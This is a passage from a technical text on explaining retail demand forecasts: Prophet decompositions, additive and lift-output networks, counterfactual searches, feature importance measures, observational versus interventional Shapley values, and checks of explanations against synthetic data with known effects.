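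Sundararajan and Najmi point out that integrated gradients needs a well-defined gradient, which rules out models made of many decision trees. Retailers often use such models, whose forecasts jump when an input crosses a threshold. For these models, an analyst can switch drivers off or compute Shapley values instead.

NeuralForecast, a free library from Nixtla, uses integrated gradients by default, with a baseline that sets every input, including past sales, to zero. To divide the lift, an analyst needs the no-event baseline instead. Nixtla's tutorial also shows how to check the result by adding the parts to the baseline forecast and comparing the total with the model's forecast. In its example, the two match to within 0.1%.

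### Models whose parts add up by design

Some models produce a forecast by adding up separate parts, so there is nothing left to divide. The best known is probably Prophet, a free forecasting program from Meta. Its formula is

*y*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) + error

where *g* is the trend, *s* covers patterns that repeat every week or year, and *h* covers holidays and other events.

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, shows a Prophet forecast for a food product at Walmart on Memorial Day, 30 May 2016, on a screen built for an experiment with forecasters. The trend level is 72 units. Prophet subtracts 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it is a Monday, and adds 43.1 for the holiday:

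72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1 = 70.2

The screen rounds this to 70. The no-event baseline is 27.1 and the lift is 43.1, regardless of the order in which the parts are added. The model predicts that the holiday will more than double sales, but a planner who saw only a level of 72 and a forecast of 70 might think nothing unusual was happening.

The total may be more dependable than its parts. Memorial Day always falls on a Monday in late May, so Prophet has no data for the holiday on another weekday or in another season. It has to estimate the usual level for such a day from other Mondays and the surrounding weeks. If that estimate is too low, an overestimated holiday effect can offset the error, and the forecast will look equally good.

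Simple addition also can't represent interactions. If an analyst fitted an additive formula to the shop's 52 weekly forecasts by least squares, it would give about 172 crates for the busiest week instead of 190, with 42 credited to the promotion and 30 to the holiday. This explanation would be easy to follow, but the shop would run out of the drink. Prophet has a version that multiplies effects, but with the lifts of 40% and 20% from the shop's other weeks, it would give 168 crates, which is also too low.

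Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, keep the addition but allow some interactions. Their model adds an effect for each driver to a starting level. The user orders the drivers, and each effect can depend on earlier drivers but not later ones. The paper uses the order weekday, price, promotion, holiday. In the shop, the promotion would therefore add 40 crates whether or not there was a holiday, while the holiday would add 20 in an ordinary week and 50 in a promotion week. The level and effects add up to the forecast of 190, and the division is the same as adding the promotion first and then the holiday.

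So the order still matters, although the user now chooses it before training the model. Feddersen and Cleophas suggest putting the most frequent drivers first, which limits the number of interactions. This is a reasonable rule for building a model, but it attributes the whole interaction to the holiday. A manager deciding whether to run the promotion needs the figure of 70, and must rerun the model without the promotion to get it.

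The restriction had little effect on accuracy in their tests. They compared the model with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network without that restriction. The model's average error was 5% lower on data from Walmart, about the same on data from a medium-sized retailer, and 4% higher on data from Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. Prophet's error was around 50% higher than the model's on all three. However, they tested only products with large and fairly steady sales, and the model tended to do worse after a sudden change in the level of sales.

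The part of the network that estimates the level receives past sales but no record of past promotions, so it may count extra sales from a recent promotion as a rise in ordinary demand. The model also measures price against the average of the last 20 days. If a discount lasts longer than that, the average falls to the discounted price and the price effect shrinks to zero. The model must then attribute the extra sales to something else, most likely the level.

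Another design uses one network output for the baseline and another for the lift. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, describe a model of this kind. Leaving out some detail, its formula is

log forecast = log recent sales + *b*(*x*₀) + *g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*₀)

The baseline part, *b*, takes only an empty plan as input, so changing the real plan can't change the baseline. When nothing is planned, *x* equals *x*₀, the two *g* terms cancel and the lift is exactly zero. Because the formula uses logarithms, the lift acts as a multiplier on the baseline. For the shop's busiest week, the multiplier would be 1.9, shown in the explanation as 90 crates on top of a baseline of 100. An analyst would still have to divide the 90 between the promotion and the holiday using one of the earlier methods. The design also doesn't guarantee that the baseline or the lift is accurate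 for actual sales, so both need separate tests.

On some of their data, Iyer and Dabbeeru add a correction for customers who switch brands. They estimate what share of the promoted items' combined lift remains as extra sales for the whole category, and scale every item's forecast to match. Suppose the shop also sells a second drink, not on promotion, with the same baseline of 100 crates, and the category keeps half of the first drink's lift. The combined forecast then falls from 240 crates to 220, which reduces the first drink's forecast from 140 to about 128 and the second's from 100 to about 92. The promotion now adds about 28 crates to the first drink and takes about 8 from the second, so a manager who wants its full effect has to compute the lift for both. Iyer and Dabbeeru warn that the estimated share does not establish where the extra sales came from, because shops don't choose their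 promotions at random.

Iyer and Dabbeeru's network has a built-in lift output, but it was clearly less accurate in weeks with price cuts than LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. This was true in all six product categories they studied from the Chicago supermarket chain Dominick's. Those are the weeks when a merchant most wants to know the lift. LightGBM has no separate lift output, but the lift can be calculated by running it with and without the promotion and subtracting the two forecasts. Iyer and Dabbeeru recommend averaging the two models' forecasts in most cases, and the lift of the averaged forecast is the average of the two lifts.

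*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) includes a version that uses two models. One forecasts sales for the week with nothing planned, and a simpler one estimates how much the plan changes them. The simpler model is log-linear, so each driver multiplies sales by an amount an analyst can read from the fitted formula. A shop can therefore use a complicated model for ordinary demand without making the promotion's effect equally hard to inspect.

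### Working backwards from a target

A manager may ask what would bring the forecast to a certain number, rather than what a promotion adds. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) presents *ForecastCF*, a program that searches for changes to past sales that would do this. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each future day. The program then uses the model's gradient to adjust the past figures a little at a time, until every forecast is within its limits or the program reaches a maximum number of attempts. At each step, the calculation leaves out days whose forecasts are already within the limits.

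In an example from Wang and colleagues, the program changes the last 14 days of a product's sales so that the forecasts for the next 12 days rise. They suggest that marketing or price changes could produce such a sales pattern. But because past sales can't be changed, the example mainly shows an analyst what recent sales history the model would need as input to forecast growth.

A shop can do more with Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, which changes outside inputs such as advertising and leaves past sales alone. The search minimises

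Σ *w*ₜ (targetₜ − forecastₜ)² + λ × (size of the changes)

The weights *w*ₜ set how much each period matters, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. The user can restrict the search to inputs that somebody controls, which excludes the weather. The user can also penalize some changes more heavily than others.

Suppose the shop has room for only 170 crates in its busiest week, and the forecast rises linearly from 120 crates with no discount to 190 with the full discount. If the penalty is the square of the fraction cut from the discount, a λ of 100 gives 72% of the planned discount and a forecast of just over 170. A λ of 4,900 gives 86% of the discount and a forecast of 180, which is 10 crates more than the shop can hold. The analyst should therefore check the final forecast instead of assuming that the search reached its target.

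With a complicated model, several quite different changes may work equally well, and Kinjo notes that it is generally hard to guarantee a single best answer. A manager would be better off seeing two or three of these changes. Kinjo also applies the search to past periods, partly because the future values of many inputs are unknown. This is less of a problem for a shop because it usually knows its own promotions several weeks ahead.

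### When an event affects several periods

A promotion can change the forecasts for later weeks as well as its own, so the lift is a list with one figure for each week. Suppose the baseline is 100 crates in each of three weeks, and the forecasts with a promotion in the first week are 140, 94 and 98. The lifts are 40, −6 and −2, and the total is 32. The manager needs the 40 to order stock for the first week and the 32 to judge whether the promotion is worthwhile.

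Many models use their forecast for one week as an input for the next. The analyst has to run these models through the whole sequence twice, once with the promotion and once without. If the analyst removed only the week-one promotion and kept the original forecast of 140 as the sales history for week two, the week-two baseline would still contain the promotion's effect. Iyer and Dabbeeru's network avoids this by carrying two versions of each product's condition from week to week, one under the real plan and one with nothing planned.

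If there are several drivers, the analyst can divide each week's lift separately and add up the results, or divide the total. Both give the same answer for all the methods in the table. The answer does depend on whether a promotion lasting several weeks counts as one driver or several. Treating it as one is right if the shop will run either the whole promotion or none of it. If the manager might end it a week early, the last week should be a separate driver. Splitting every event by week soon takes a lot of computation, since two events over eight weeks make 16 drivers and 65,536 combinations.

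The forecasts should also be averages if the analyst will add them up. Some software instead reports the median, the value that sales are equally likely to be above or below. Iyer and Dabbeeru found that one model's median forecasts added up to far less than total sales at Walmart, where many items sell nothing on most days. If an item normally sells on 30% of days and sells on 45% of days during a promotion, its median daily sales are zero in both cases. The difference between the medians is therefore zero every day, even though the promotion increases the number of selling days by half.

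## Explaining the model as a whole and explaining one forecast

A manager ordering stock for the busiest week needs a local explanation of that week's extra 90 crates. Head office needs a global explanation to decide whether the shop should use the model at all. Some commercial software provides both. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM product that helps companies predict, for example, how long a case will take. The product shows the main factors behind the model's predictions in general and what affects the prediction for each case still in progress.

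Someone approving a model should look for missing drivers as well as strange ones. Kechyn's grocery model uses 90 days of sales history, so it can't learn the effect of a holiday that comes once a year, and no explanation of its forecasts will include that effect. A shop that does much of its business at Christmas should probably reject such a model, even if the explanations of its forecasts for ordinary weeks are sensible.

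### Measures of overall importance

The simplest global explanation is an average of local ones. An analyst computes the Shapley values for each of the shop's 52 weeks, starting from the no-event baseline. The promotion gets 40 crates in ten weeks, 55 in the busiest week and none in the other 41. The holiday gets 20 crates in two weeks, 35 in the busiest and none in the other 49. The averages are

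promotion = (10 × 40 + 55) ÷ 52 = 8.75 crates a week

holiday = (2 × 20 + 35) ÷ 52 = 1.44 crates a week

By this measure, the promotion is about six times as important as the holiday. The promotion also ranks first by other common measures, but by different margins. The figures below hold if the shop's sales exactly match the forecasts.

| Measure (crates a week) | Promotion | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
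| Average contribution over the year | 8.75 | 1.44 |
| Average contribution in weeks when it happens | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Extra error after shuffling the input | 14.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra error after retraining without the input | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Rise in the average forecast if it happened every week | 41.7 | 26.3 |

The first row mixes the size of an effect with how often it occurs. A holiday contributes more than half as much as a promotion when it happens, but there are only three holiday weeks. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by plotting a dot for every case instead of a single average. Its model predicted the risk of death for 14,407 people, and the plot showed that some medical test results with little overall importance were extremely important for a few individuals.

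The third row is *permutation importance*, which *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) traces to statistician Leo Breiman. The analyst randomly shuffles one input's values among the cases, so that, for example, some promotion weeks are marked as ordinary weeks and vice versa, and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. This takes little computation because the model is not retrained. But as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes, the result does not show whether the input raises or lowers the forecasts, or by how much.

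Shuffling can also make an irrelevant input look important. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a model that subtracts one input from an identical one. The two cancel out, so they never affect a real forecast. Shuffling one of them stops them from cancelling out and triples the model's expected squared error.

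For the fourth row, the analyst trains a new model without the input. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

importance = average error without the input − average error with it

Without the promotion input, the shop's retrained model could at best forecast 120 crates in holiday weeks and 100 in all others, with an average error of 9 crates a week. This is less than the error after shuffling, because the retrained model has no information about promotions, while the old one is given false information. But retraining can miss the importance of inputs that duplicate each other. If the shop puts up a poster for every promotion and the model has both as inputs, removing either one doesn't increase the error, so both get an importance of zero. The analyst has to remove them together to see that they matter.

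Ewald and colleagues tried both shuffling and retraining on 731 days of bicycle rentals. Both methods ranked temperature, season, humidity and time since the start of the data among the six most important inputs, but in different orders. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can show both whether an input is informative alone and whether it adds anything to the other inputs.

An average of attributions can show that a model uses an input, but not whether the input makes its predictions more or less accurate, because the average takes no account of what actually happened. Lundberg and colleagues found an example in a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would last. At first, knowing whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, made the predictions more accurate. After the hospital changed its technology and staffing, the same input made them less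 accurate, though the model was still using it.

The two kinds of measure can also differ greatly in scale. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, explained a year of electricity forecasts for the German state of Baden-Württemberg. For a model called Chronos-2, past electricity use accounted for 89% of the total attribution, and holidays, temperature and sunshine accounted for the other 11%. Yet without those three inputs, the average error rose by 37%, from 156 to 214 megawatts. Past use is enough to predict most of an ordinary day, but the other inputs help on days when demand departs from its usual pattern, when a grid operator most needs a forecast.

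### Curves and simpler models

The last row of the table comes from a *partial dependence plot*, which shows how the average forecast changes with one input. *FINCH* (2025) describes a method in which the analyst sets that input to the same value in every case, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the forecasts. The shop's average forecast is 108.5 crates with no holiday in any week and 134.8 with a holiday in every week. For an input such as price, the analyst would repeat this at many values and draw a curve.

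However, a holiday would add 20 crates to the shop's forecast in each of the 41 weeks without a promotion and 50 in each of the 11 weeks with one, so the average of 26.3 is not the effect in any single week. Drawing a separate line for each week would show the two groups, though *FINCH* warns that such plots become cluttered.

Like a badly computed baseline, partial dependence can use combinations of inputs that never occur. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) lists this among the method's known problems. An *accumulated local effects* plot instead makes small changes to the input in cases that already have similar values and adds up the results, so it stays closer to weeks that could really happen.

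Another approach is to train a simple, readable model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the complicated one. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the steps for car insurance. The analyst trains the complicated model, uses it to make predictions for a set of cases, and then trains the surrogate to reproduce those predictions.

A surrogate that is accurate overall can still be wrong in the cases that matter most. The additive formula fitted to the shop's forecasts in the previous section reproduces 97% of their variation, but it is 18 crates too low in the busiest week and 9 too high in each of the other two holiday weeks. An analyst should therefore check a surrogate's largest errors as well as its average error.

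The surrogate can be too complex to read directly, as long as it is easy to analyse. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, trained LightGBM to imitate an earlier version of Chronos and then computed attributions for LightGBM. They also measured how closely the two models' forecasts agreed, which is necessary for knowing whether the attributions apply to Chronos.

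Whatever the method, a global explanation may apply only to forecasts made a certain time ahead. In Darts' example of electricity use in Zurich, the order of the most important inputs changes between forecasts made 12 hours ahead and 24 hours ahead. The model relies most on consumption at the same hour a day earlier, and how far back that hour lies in the past data depends on how far ahead the forecast is.

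### Three measures in a conflict model

Conflict forecasters may have hundreds of inputs to rank. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, forecast monthly deaths from fighting in 191 countries, up to twelve months ahead. Their model, DynAttn, has a *gate* for each input, a number that multiplies the input before it enters the rest of the network. Training penalises large gates, so an input keeps one only if it helps the forecasts enough. Iacus and colleagues select the inputs with the largest 10% of gates and calculate two more measures for each:

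ablation = average of (squared error without the input − squared error with it) ÷ squared error with it

elasticity = average of (forecast with the input raised by 10% − original forecast) ÷ original forecast

For ablation, they set the input's gate to zero without retraining the model.

The measures can pick out different inputs. According to the elasticities, the forecast for Rwanda responds most strongly to the efficiency of industrial water use, but the ablations give high values to past deaths from fighting and to stunted growth among children. An input can change a forecast a lot without making it more accurate. Water efficiency changes slowly, so even a high elasticity would not explain a jump in the forecast from one month to the next.

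An aid agency deciding which data it must keep collecting should look at the ablations. Elasticity is more relevant to how the forecast would react to a change in conditions. Iacus and colleagues warn that neither shows what causes deaths. Gates are useful mainly for narrowing the list of inputs, because later parts of the network can amplify an input that has a small gate.

Both calculations are easy to misread. DynAttn receives each input as a distance from its past average, measured in standard deviations, and the 10% change applies to that distance. If rainfall averages 100 millimetres with a standard deviation of 20, and 80 fell this month, the model's input is −1. Raising that input by 10% makes it −1.1, which corresponds to 78 millimetres, so the change lowers rainfall instead of raising it. In the ablations, Iacus and colleagues interpret a plotted value of 0.4 in Rwanda as a 40%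 rise in error. But they scaled the plot so that each country's largest value is 1, so 0.4 means 40% of the largest effect in that country.

The important inputs also vary by region. In a more detailed version of the model, deaths six and twelve months earlier have the largest gates for the area around eastern Congo, Rwanda and Burundi. For Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali, nearby violence by non-state groups has the largest gate and a drought index has the second largest. An officer in Mali who relied on a worldwide ranking might pay too little attention to drought.

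### Mistaking the average for the case, and the case for the average

The shop's manager could make the same mistake with the holiday. In the busiest week it accounts for 35 of the 90 extra crates, but its yearly average is only 1.44 crates, which looks small enough to ignore. A manager who ignored it would order 140 crates for that week and run 50 short.

Hertel and colleagues found the same pattern in electricity forecasts. The holiday input received only 4.5% of Chronos-2's attribution over the year, yet it clearly lowered the forecast for 1 May, a public holiday, and raised it for the following day. Kechyn's results show the opposite problem with promotions, which people expect to matter but which contributed little to the forecast for most combinations of item and store. Saying that the model uses promotions is therefore accurate, but it explains most of the individual forecasts poorly.

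People can also mistake a few local explanations for the model's general rule. Suppose the manager reads that the promotion added 55 crates in the busiest week and concludes that every promotion adds 55. The manager would then order 155 crates instead of 140 in each of the ten weeks with only a promotion, a total of 150 unwanted crates over the year.

This error is easy to make because, as Miller found, people tend to ask about surprises, so the explanations a manager reads will come disproportionately from unusual weeks. Choosing weeks at random would remove that bias but could easily miss rare events. Five random weeks from the shop's year would include no holiday about 73% of the time. Choosing a few weeks of each kind is better.

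A supplier can reduce both errors by stating where an explanation applies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching this information to every explanation. In one of its examples, a rejected loan applicant is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that it also applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. For the shop, the card might read, "The promotion adds 55 crates because there is also a holiday. In other weeks it adds 40."

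### Unstable explanations and hidden opposites

Generalising from a local explanation is especially risky if similar cases have different explanations. Günther and colleagues looked at one patient in a medical data set and the 50 most similar patients. Age raised the model's prediction for some of these patients and lowered it for others. A doctor who saw only the first patient's explanation could not have known this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites the computer scientists Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations and found that common methods often do not provide them.

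Some of the variation may come from the calculation itself. Methods that sample at random can give a different explanation each time they are run on the same forecast. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measures this noise by repeating the calculation with different random numbers. If the explanations for two similar weeks differ by no more than repeated runs for one week do, the difference is not meaningful.

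If the difference is larger than the noise, the model may treat the two cases differently. A model made of decision trees might add 40 crates for a discount of 20% and nothing for a discount of 19%. The explanations for two weeks with these discounts would look inconsistent, but both would be faithful to the model. Smoothing the explanations would hide a fault that the analyst should know about, since customers are unlikely to behave so differently over one percentage point.

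*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient-based local explanation can reveal something about a complicated model if one also knows that the explanation changes little among nearby cases. Without that knowledge, the same explanation may reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere. This supports reporting how much explanations vary, for example by showing the manager the promotion's contribution next to its range in similar weeks.

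Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average over cases, as they did in Merrick and Taly's average over references. Suppose a holiday adds 20 crates to the forecast for each of 20 shops near the beach and subtracts 20 from the forecast for each of 20 shops near offices. The average effect is zero, and a partial dependence plot for all 40 shops would be flat. A regional director might conclude that the model ignores holidays, although they change every shop's forecast. Averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs gives 20 crates, which shows that holidays matter but not that they raise some forecasts and lower others.

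One remedy is to report the spread of the individual effects next to their average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does this to detect inputs whose effects depend on other inputs. In this example the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 20, so the average does not describe any shop.

The analyst can then divide the cases into groups with similar effects and explain each group separately. *GRANITE* (2026) does this with bicycle rentals. Whether a day is a working day matters only in combination with other inputs, so measures that include such combinations rank it differently from measures that leave them out. Splitting the data into three groups greatly reduced the disagreement between explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls within each group when an input is missing. It found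 that common local methods can identify the wrong inputs even when the inputs are unrelated to one another and the calculations are exact, which is a reason not to rely on single-case explanations alone.

### Checking each forecast against the general pattern

Widener and colleagues write that forecasting often requires both local and global explanations, but that existing methods do not consistently support the two together. A shop can combine them with a fairly simple procedure:

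1. Before using the model, compute local explanations for at least a year of past forecasts.
2. Sort the weeks into kinds, and record the usual range of each driver's contribution in each kind.
3. Compare every new local explanation with the range for that kind of week.
4. If a contribution falls outside the range, find out why before placing the order.

The local and global explanations must use the same method and baseline. If the software measured the shop's contributions from the yearly average instead of the no-event baseline, the average size of the promotion's contribution would be 14.0 crates instead of 8.75, because the promotion would also have a nonzero contribution in ordinary weeks.

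The first step can take a lot of computing. Hertel and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to explain one forecast from Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes to explain one from TabPFN-TS. At those speeds, explaining a year of daily forecasts would take half an hour for Chronos-2 and 37 hours for TabPFN-TS.

Suppose the promotion contributes only 5 crates to one week's forecast, when it usually contributes 40. The analyst should first check the inputs, since somebody may have entered the wrong dates or discount. If the inputs are right, there may be a good reason for the difference. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives an example with artificial electricity data, in which a holiday had a smaller effect than usual because it fell on a Sunday, when demand is already low. In such a case, the analyst should add a new kind of day to the list and leave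 the forecast alone.

At other times the departure reveals a fault. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, Chronos-2 forecast too little electricity use. The local explanation shows that the holiday input correctly raised the forecast, but the previous day's low demand pulled it down. A planner who knew that the previous day had been a holiday could have recognised its demand as a poor guide and raised the forecast.

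The procedure works less well for rare events. The shop has only one week a year with both a promotion and a holiday, so there is no usual range to compare it with. The analyst can still run the model without each event to see whether the changes look reasonable, but the manager should treat the forecast for that week with more caution than the others.

A forecast can also match the usual pattern and still be wrong, so the analyst should repeat the comparison once the actual sales are known. Lundberg and colleagues did this by dividing a model's error, rather than its prediction, among the inputs. To test the method, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms in the hospital data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the error credited to one of the room inputs changed clearly when the swap began. They also found a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records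 that nobody had noticed, which affected the input for general anaesthesia.

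## Checking the explanation against the model and the world

The shop's manager reads that the promotion adds 40 crates to next week's forecast. An analyst can check whether this explanation is faithful to the model using the model alone. Checking whether it is correct requires evidence of what customers would have bought without the promotion, which ordinary sales records rarely contain.

### Hiding inputs to test an attribution

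In a *deletion test*, an analyst hides a model's inputs one at a time, starting with the one an attribution ranks most important, and measures how far the forecast moves. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should move further in the first few steps than when the analyst hides inputs in random order. In an *insertion test*, the analyst starts with every input hidden, reveals the most important ones first, and measures how quickly the original forecast returns.

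In the shop's busiest week, hiding the promotion first lowers the forecast by 70 crates and hiding the holiday first lowers it by 50, so hiding one of the two at random lowers it by 60 on average. A ranking that puts the promotion first therefore beats random order by 10 crates at that step.

Kechyn ran both tests on 30 item-store combinations drawn at random from those the grocery model covers. The gap between the attribution's order and random order averaged 0.22 in the deletion test and 0.27 in the insertion test. Average gaps this large would be unlikely if the ranking were no better than random (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01). But the individual gaps varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they followed a bell curve, the attribution would do worse than random order for about 18% of combinations in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. A planner therefore can't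 infer from the average result that the explanation for a particular item is faithful.

The tests also seem to have checked a different explanation from the one a planner would read. Kechyn's main method gives credit to whole groups of inputs, but a deletion test needs a rank for each input. The ranking here appears to come from SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. Kechyn had decided against adding up SHAP values within each group because positive and negative values could cancel out. Also, for an item that was almost always on promotion, the sum for promotions could be near zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model did not use promotions.

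Kechyn used the SHAP values to see how much promotions mattered to the forecast. He took 40 combinations with promotions on between 15% and 85% of days, and divided the average size of the attributions on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, so promotion days typically mattered about as much to the forecast as other days. About 20% of the ratios were above 2, and a few very high ones pulled the mean up to 2.70. The model had no information about future promotions, so these figures are not evidence that shoppers ignore promotions.

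Deletion tests can also disagree with one another. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) replaced a model's inputs in order of importance and measured what share they had to replace before the forecast moved by 10%. For a model made of decision trees that forecast drugstore sales, the share was 15% to 23% with SHAP's ranking and about 60% with a random one. For one neural network, a simpler method that replaces each input with its average beat SHAP on this measure. SHAP did better on another test, which measured how far the forecast moved after the top ten inputs were replaced.

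### True to the model or true to the data

To hide an input, an analyst has to replace it with something, and researchers disagree about what. In the earlier example, a poster accompanies every promotion, but the model ignores it. If half of all weeks have a promotion, and the forecast is 140 crates in those weeks and 100 in the others, the average forecast is 120. An explanation of a promotion week then divides the 20-crate difference from that average among the inputs.

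*Observational* Shapley values average over the past weeks that match the inputs already revealed. Every week with a poster has a promotion, so revealing the poster first raises the expected forecast from 120 to 140 crates, and revealing the promotion afterwards adds nothing. If the promotion is revealed first, it gets all 20 crates. Averaging the two orders gives the poster and the promotion 10 crates each. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the hidden inputs from all past weeks. Revealing the poster therefore changes nothing, and the promotion gets all 20 crates.

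Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*) use a similar example to argue for the interventional version. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, regardless of the causal relationships outside the computer. To find the effect of one input, the analyst should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as usual. They also compared the two versions on linear models and found that the interventional one had smaller errors. However, they measured those errors against each input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. For a linear model, that is the definition of the interventional value, so the comparison can't show which definition is better.

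Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management. Aas and colleagues objected that the interventional version runs the model on cases that never occur, such as a promotion without its poster, and can give implausibly large credit to inputs that usually move together.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that the choice between the interventional and observational methods depends on the purpose. In their first example, a model predicts whether people will default on loans, and applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because some of the changes made under the observational ranking were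 to inputs that the model barely used.

In their second example, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one. The model had used only some genes from each group of genes that were active together, and the observational values spread the credit to the rest of the group. A biologist choosing genes to test would want those on the list too. But Chen and colleagues got much the same benefit with interventional values by training a different linear model that spreads credit among related genes. That took seconds, while one step of the observational calculation took six hours.

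*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more pessimistic. It argues that fixing the mathematical faults of these methods adds new complications, such as the need to reason about causes.

For a planner, Janzing and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because the lift is itself an interventional quantity. A manager who read observational values might spend money on more posters. But neither observational nor interventional values show what customers would do. An attribution that is true to the data follows the patterns in the sales records, which can still mislead about causes.

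Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% treated the explanations as facts about the data rather than about the model. They then tested both methods on artificial data with simple linear effects. The attributions often had the wrong sign, even when the inputs were unrelated to each other and the model was accurate. This is partly because SHAP measures from the average. If the usual discount is 10%, a discount of 5% gets a negative value, even though discounts raise sales. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using such explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in other ways.

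### Eight checks and a known answer

Data with known effects help show whether an explanation is correct. Iyer generated such data and used them to run eight checks on the network he and Dabbeeru had built, which has separate baseline and lift outputs. He also ran the applicable checks on LightGBM, which combines decision trees. He set the pass rules for the first six checks before seeing any results.

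| Check | What should happen | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Baseline and lift add up to the forecast, and an empty plan has no lift | Errors below 0.1% of the largest forecast |
| Randomisation | Replacing trained parts of the network with random numbers changes the ranking of the lifts | Correlation with the old ranking below 0.5 |
| Repeated training | Copies trained from different random starts rank the lifts alike | Correlation of at least 0.7 |
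| Price direction | A deeper price cut does not lower the forecast | Fewer than 1% of steps fail |
| Actual sales | Forecasts and lifts resemble what sold in weeks with something planned | Total forecast 80% to 125% of sales, and a rank correlation of at least 0.3 for lifts |
| Second model | The lifts rank like LightGBM's | Correlation of at least 0.5 |
| Measured effect | The response to a lasting price change matches a measured response | None |
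| Stored plan | An analyst can recover the plan from the network's internal state | None |

The artificial data cover 20 items in 18 stores for 260 weeks. Besides the promotions and displays already described, each item has random spells of strong and weak demand, which the models can't observe directly. A temporary price cut of 10% raises sales by about 30%, while a lasting cut of the same size raises them by about 5%. The corresponding price *elasticities*, roughly the percentage change in sales for a 1% rise in price, are −2.5 and −0.5.

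Iyer made two versions of this world. In one, the stores plan price cuts, promotions and displays at random. In the other, they plan them more often in weeks when demand is strong anyway. The ranges below cover three copies of the network.

| Result | Plans at random | Plans in strong weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Network's total lift ÷ true lift | 1.10 to 1.14 | 1.33 to 1.40 |
| Network's lift for displays ÷ true lift | 0.91 to 1.02 | 1.81 to 1.93 |
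| LightGBM's total lift ÷ true lift | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Network's forecast error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Network's elasticity for lasting price changes (truth: −0.5) | −2.42 to −2.37 | −3.25 to −3.12 |

When the stores promoted in strong weeks, the network's forecasts became more accurate but its lifts became less correct. It still passed the checks on sums, repeated training, price direction, actual sales and agreement with LightGBM. Two of the three copies failed the randomisation check, but that check was useless here because even a network full of random numbers ranks the lifts in roughly the right order. The lift is always zero in a week with nothing planned and tends to be larger for popular items. Iyer changed the settings of the artificial world in eight ways, and the network overstated the total lift by 23% to 42% in all of them.

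The checks did catch some cruder faults. Iyer trained several models on shuffled prices, so they could not learn what a price cut does. These models gave promotions about twice their true lift, because promotions usually come with price cuts. They passed the check against actual sales but failed the price-direction check, with a deeper price cut lowering their forecasts in 27% to 50% of steps. LightGBM trained on the real prices also failed this check, in 8% to 10% of steps, although its lifts were much closer to the truth. A failure is therefore a reason to look more closely rather than proof that the lifts are wrong.

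Another network, trained on shuffled promotions and displays, credited promotions with only 14% of their true lift and price cuts with too much. Its total lift passed almost every check. Iyer found the fault only by comparing each driver's lift with LightGBM's, a comparison he added after the first results.

The elasticities in the last row of the table are 4.7 to 6.5 times too large. If the shop raised the drink's regular price by 10%, sales would fall from 100 crates to about 95, but a model with an elasticity of −2.4 would forecast about 80. Promoting in strong weeks can't be the main cause, because the error is nearly as large when promotion plans are random. The network seems to have learned about prices mostly from temporary cuts and to treat a lasting change as if it were temporary. LightGBM, whose inputs include each item's recent prices, gave elasticities of −0.64 and −0.70. Only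 the comparison with a measured effect revealed the network's error.

### Why promoting in strong weeks inflates the lift

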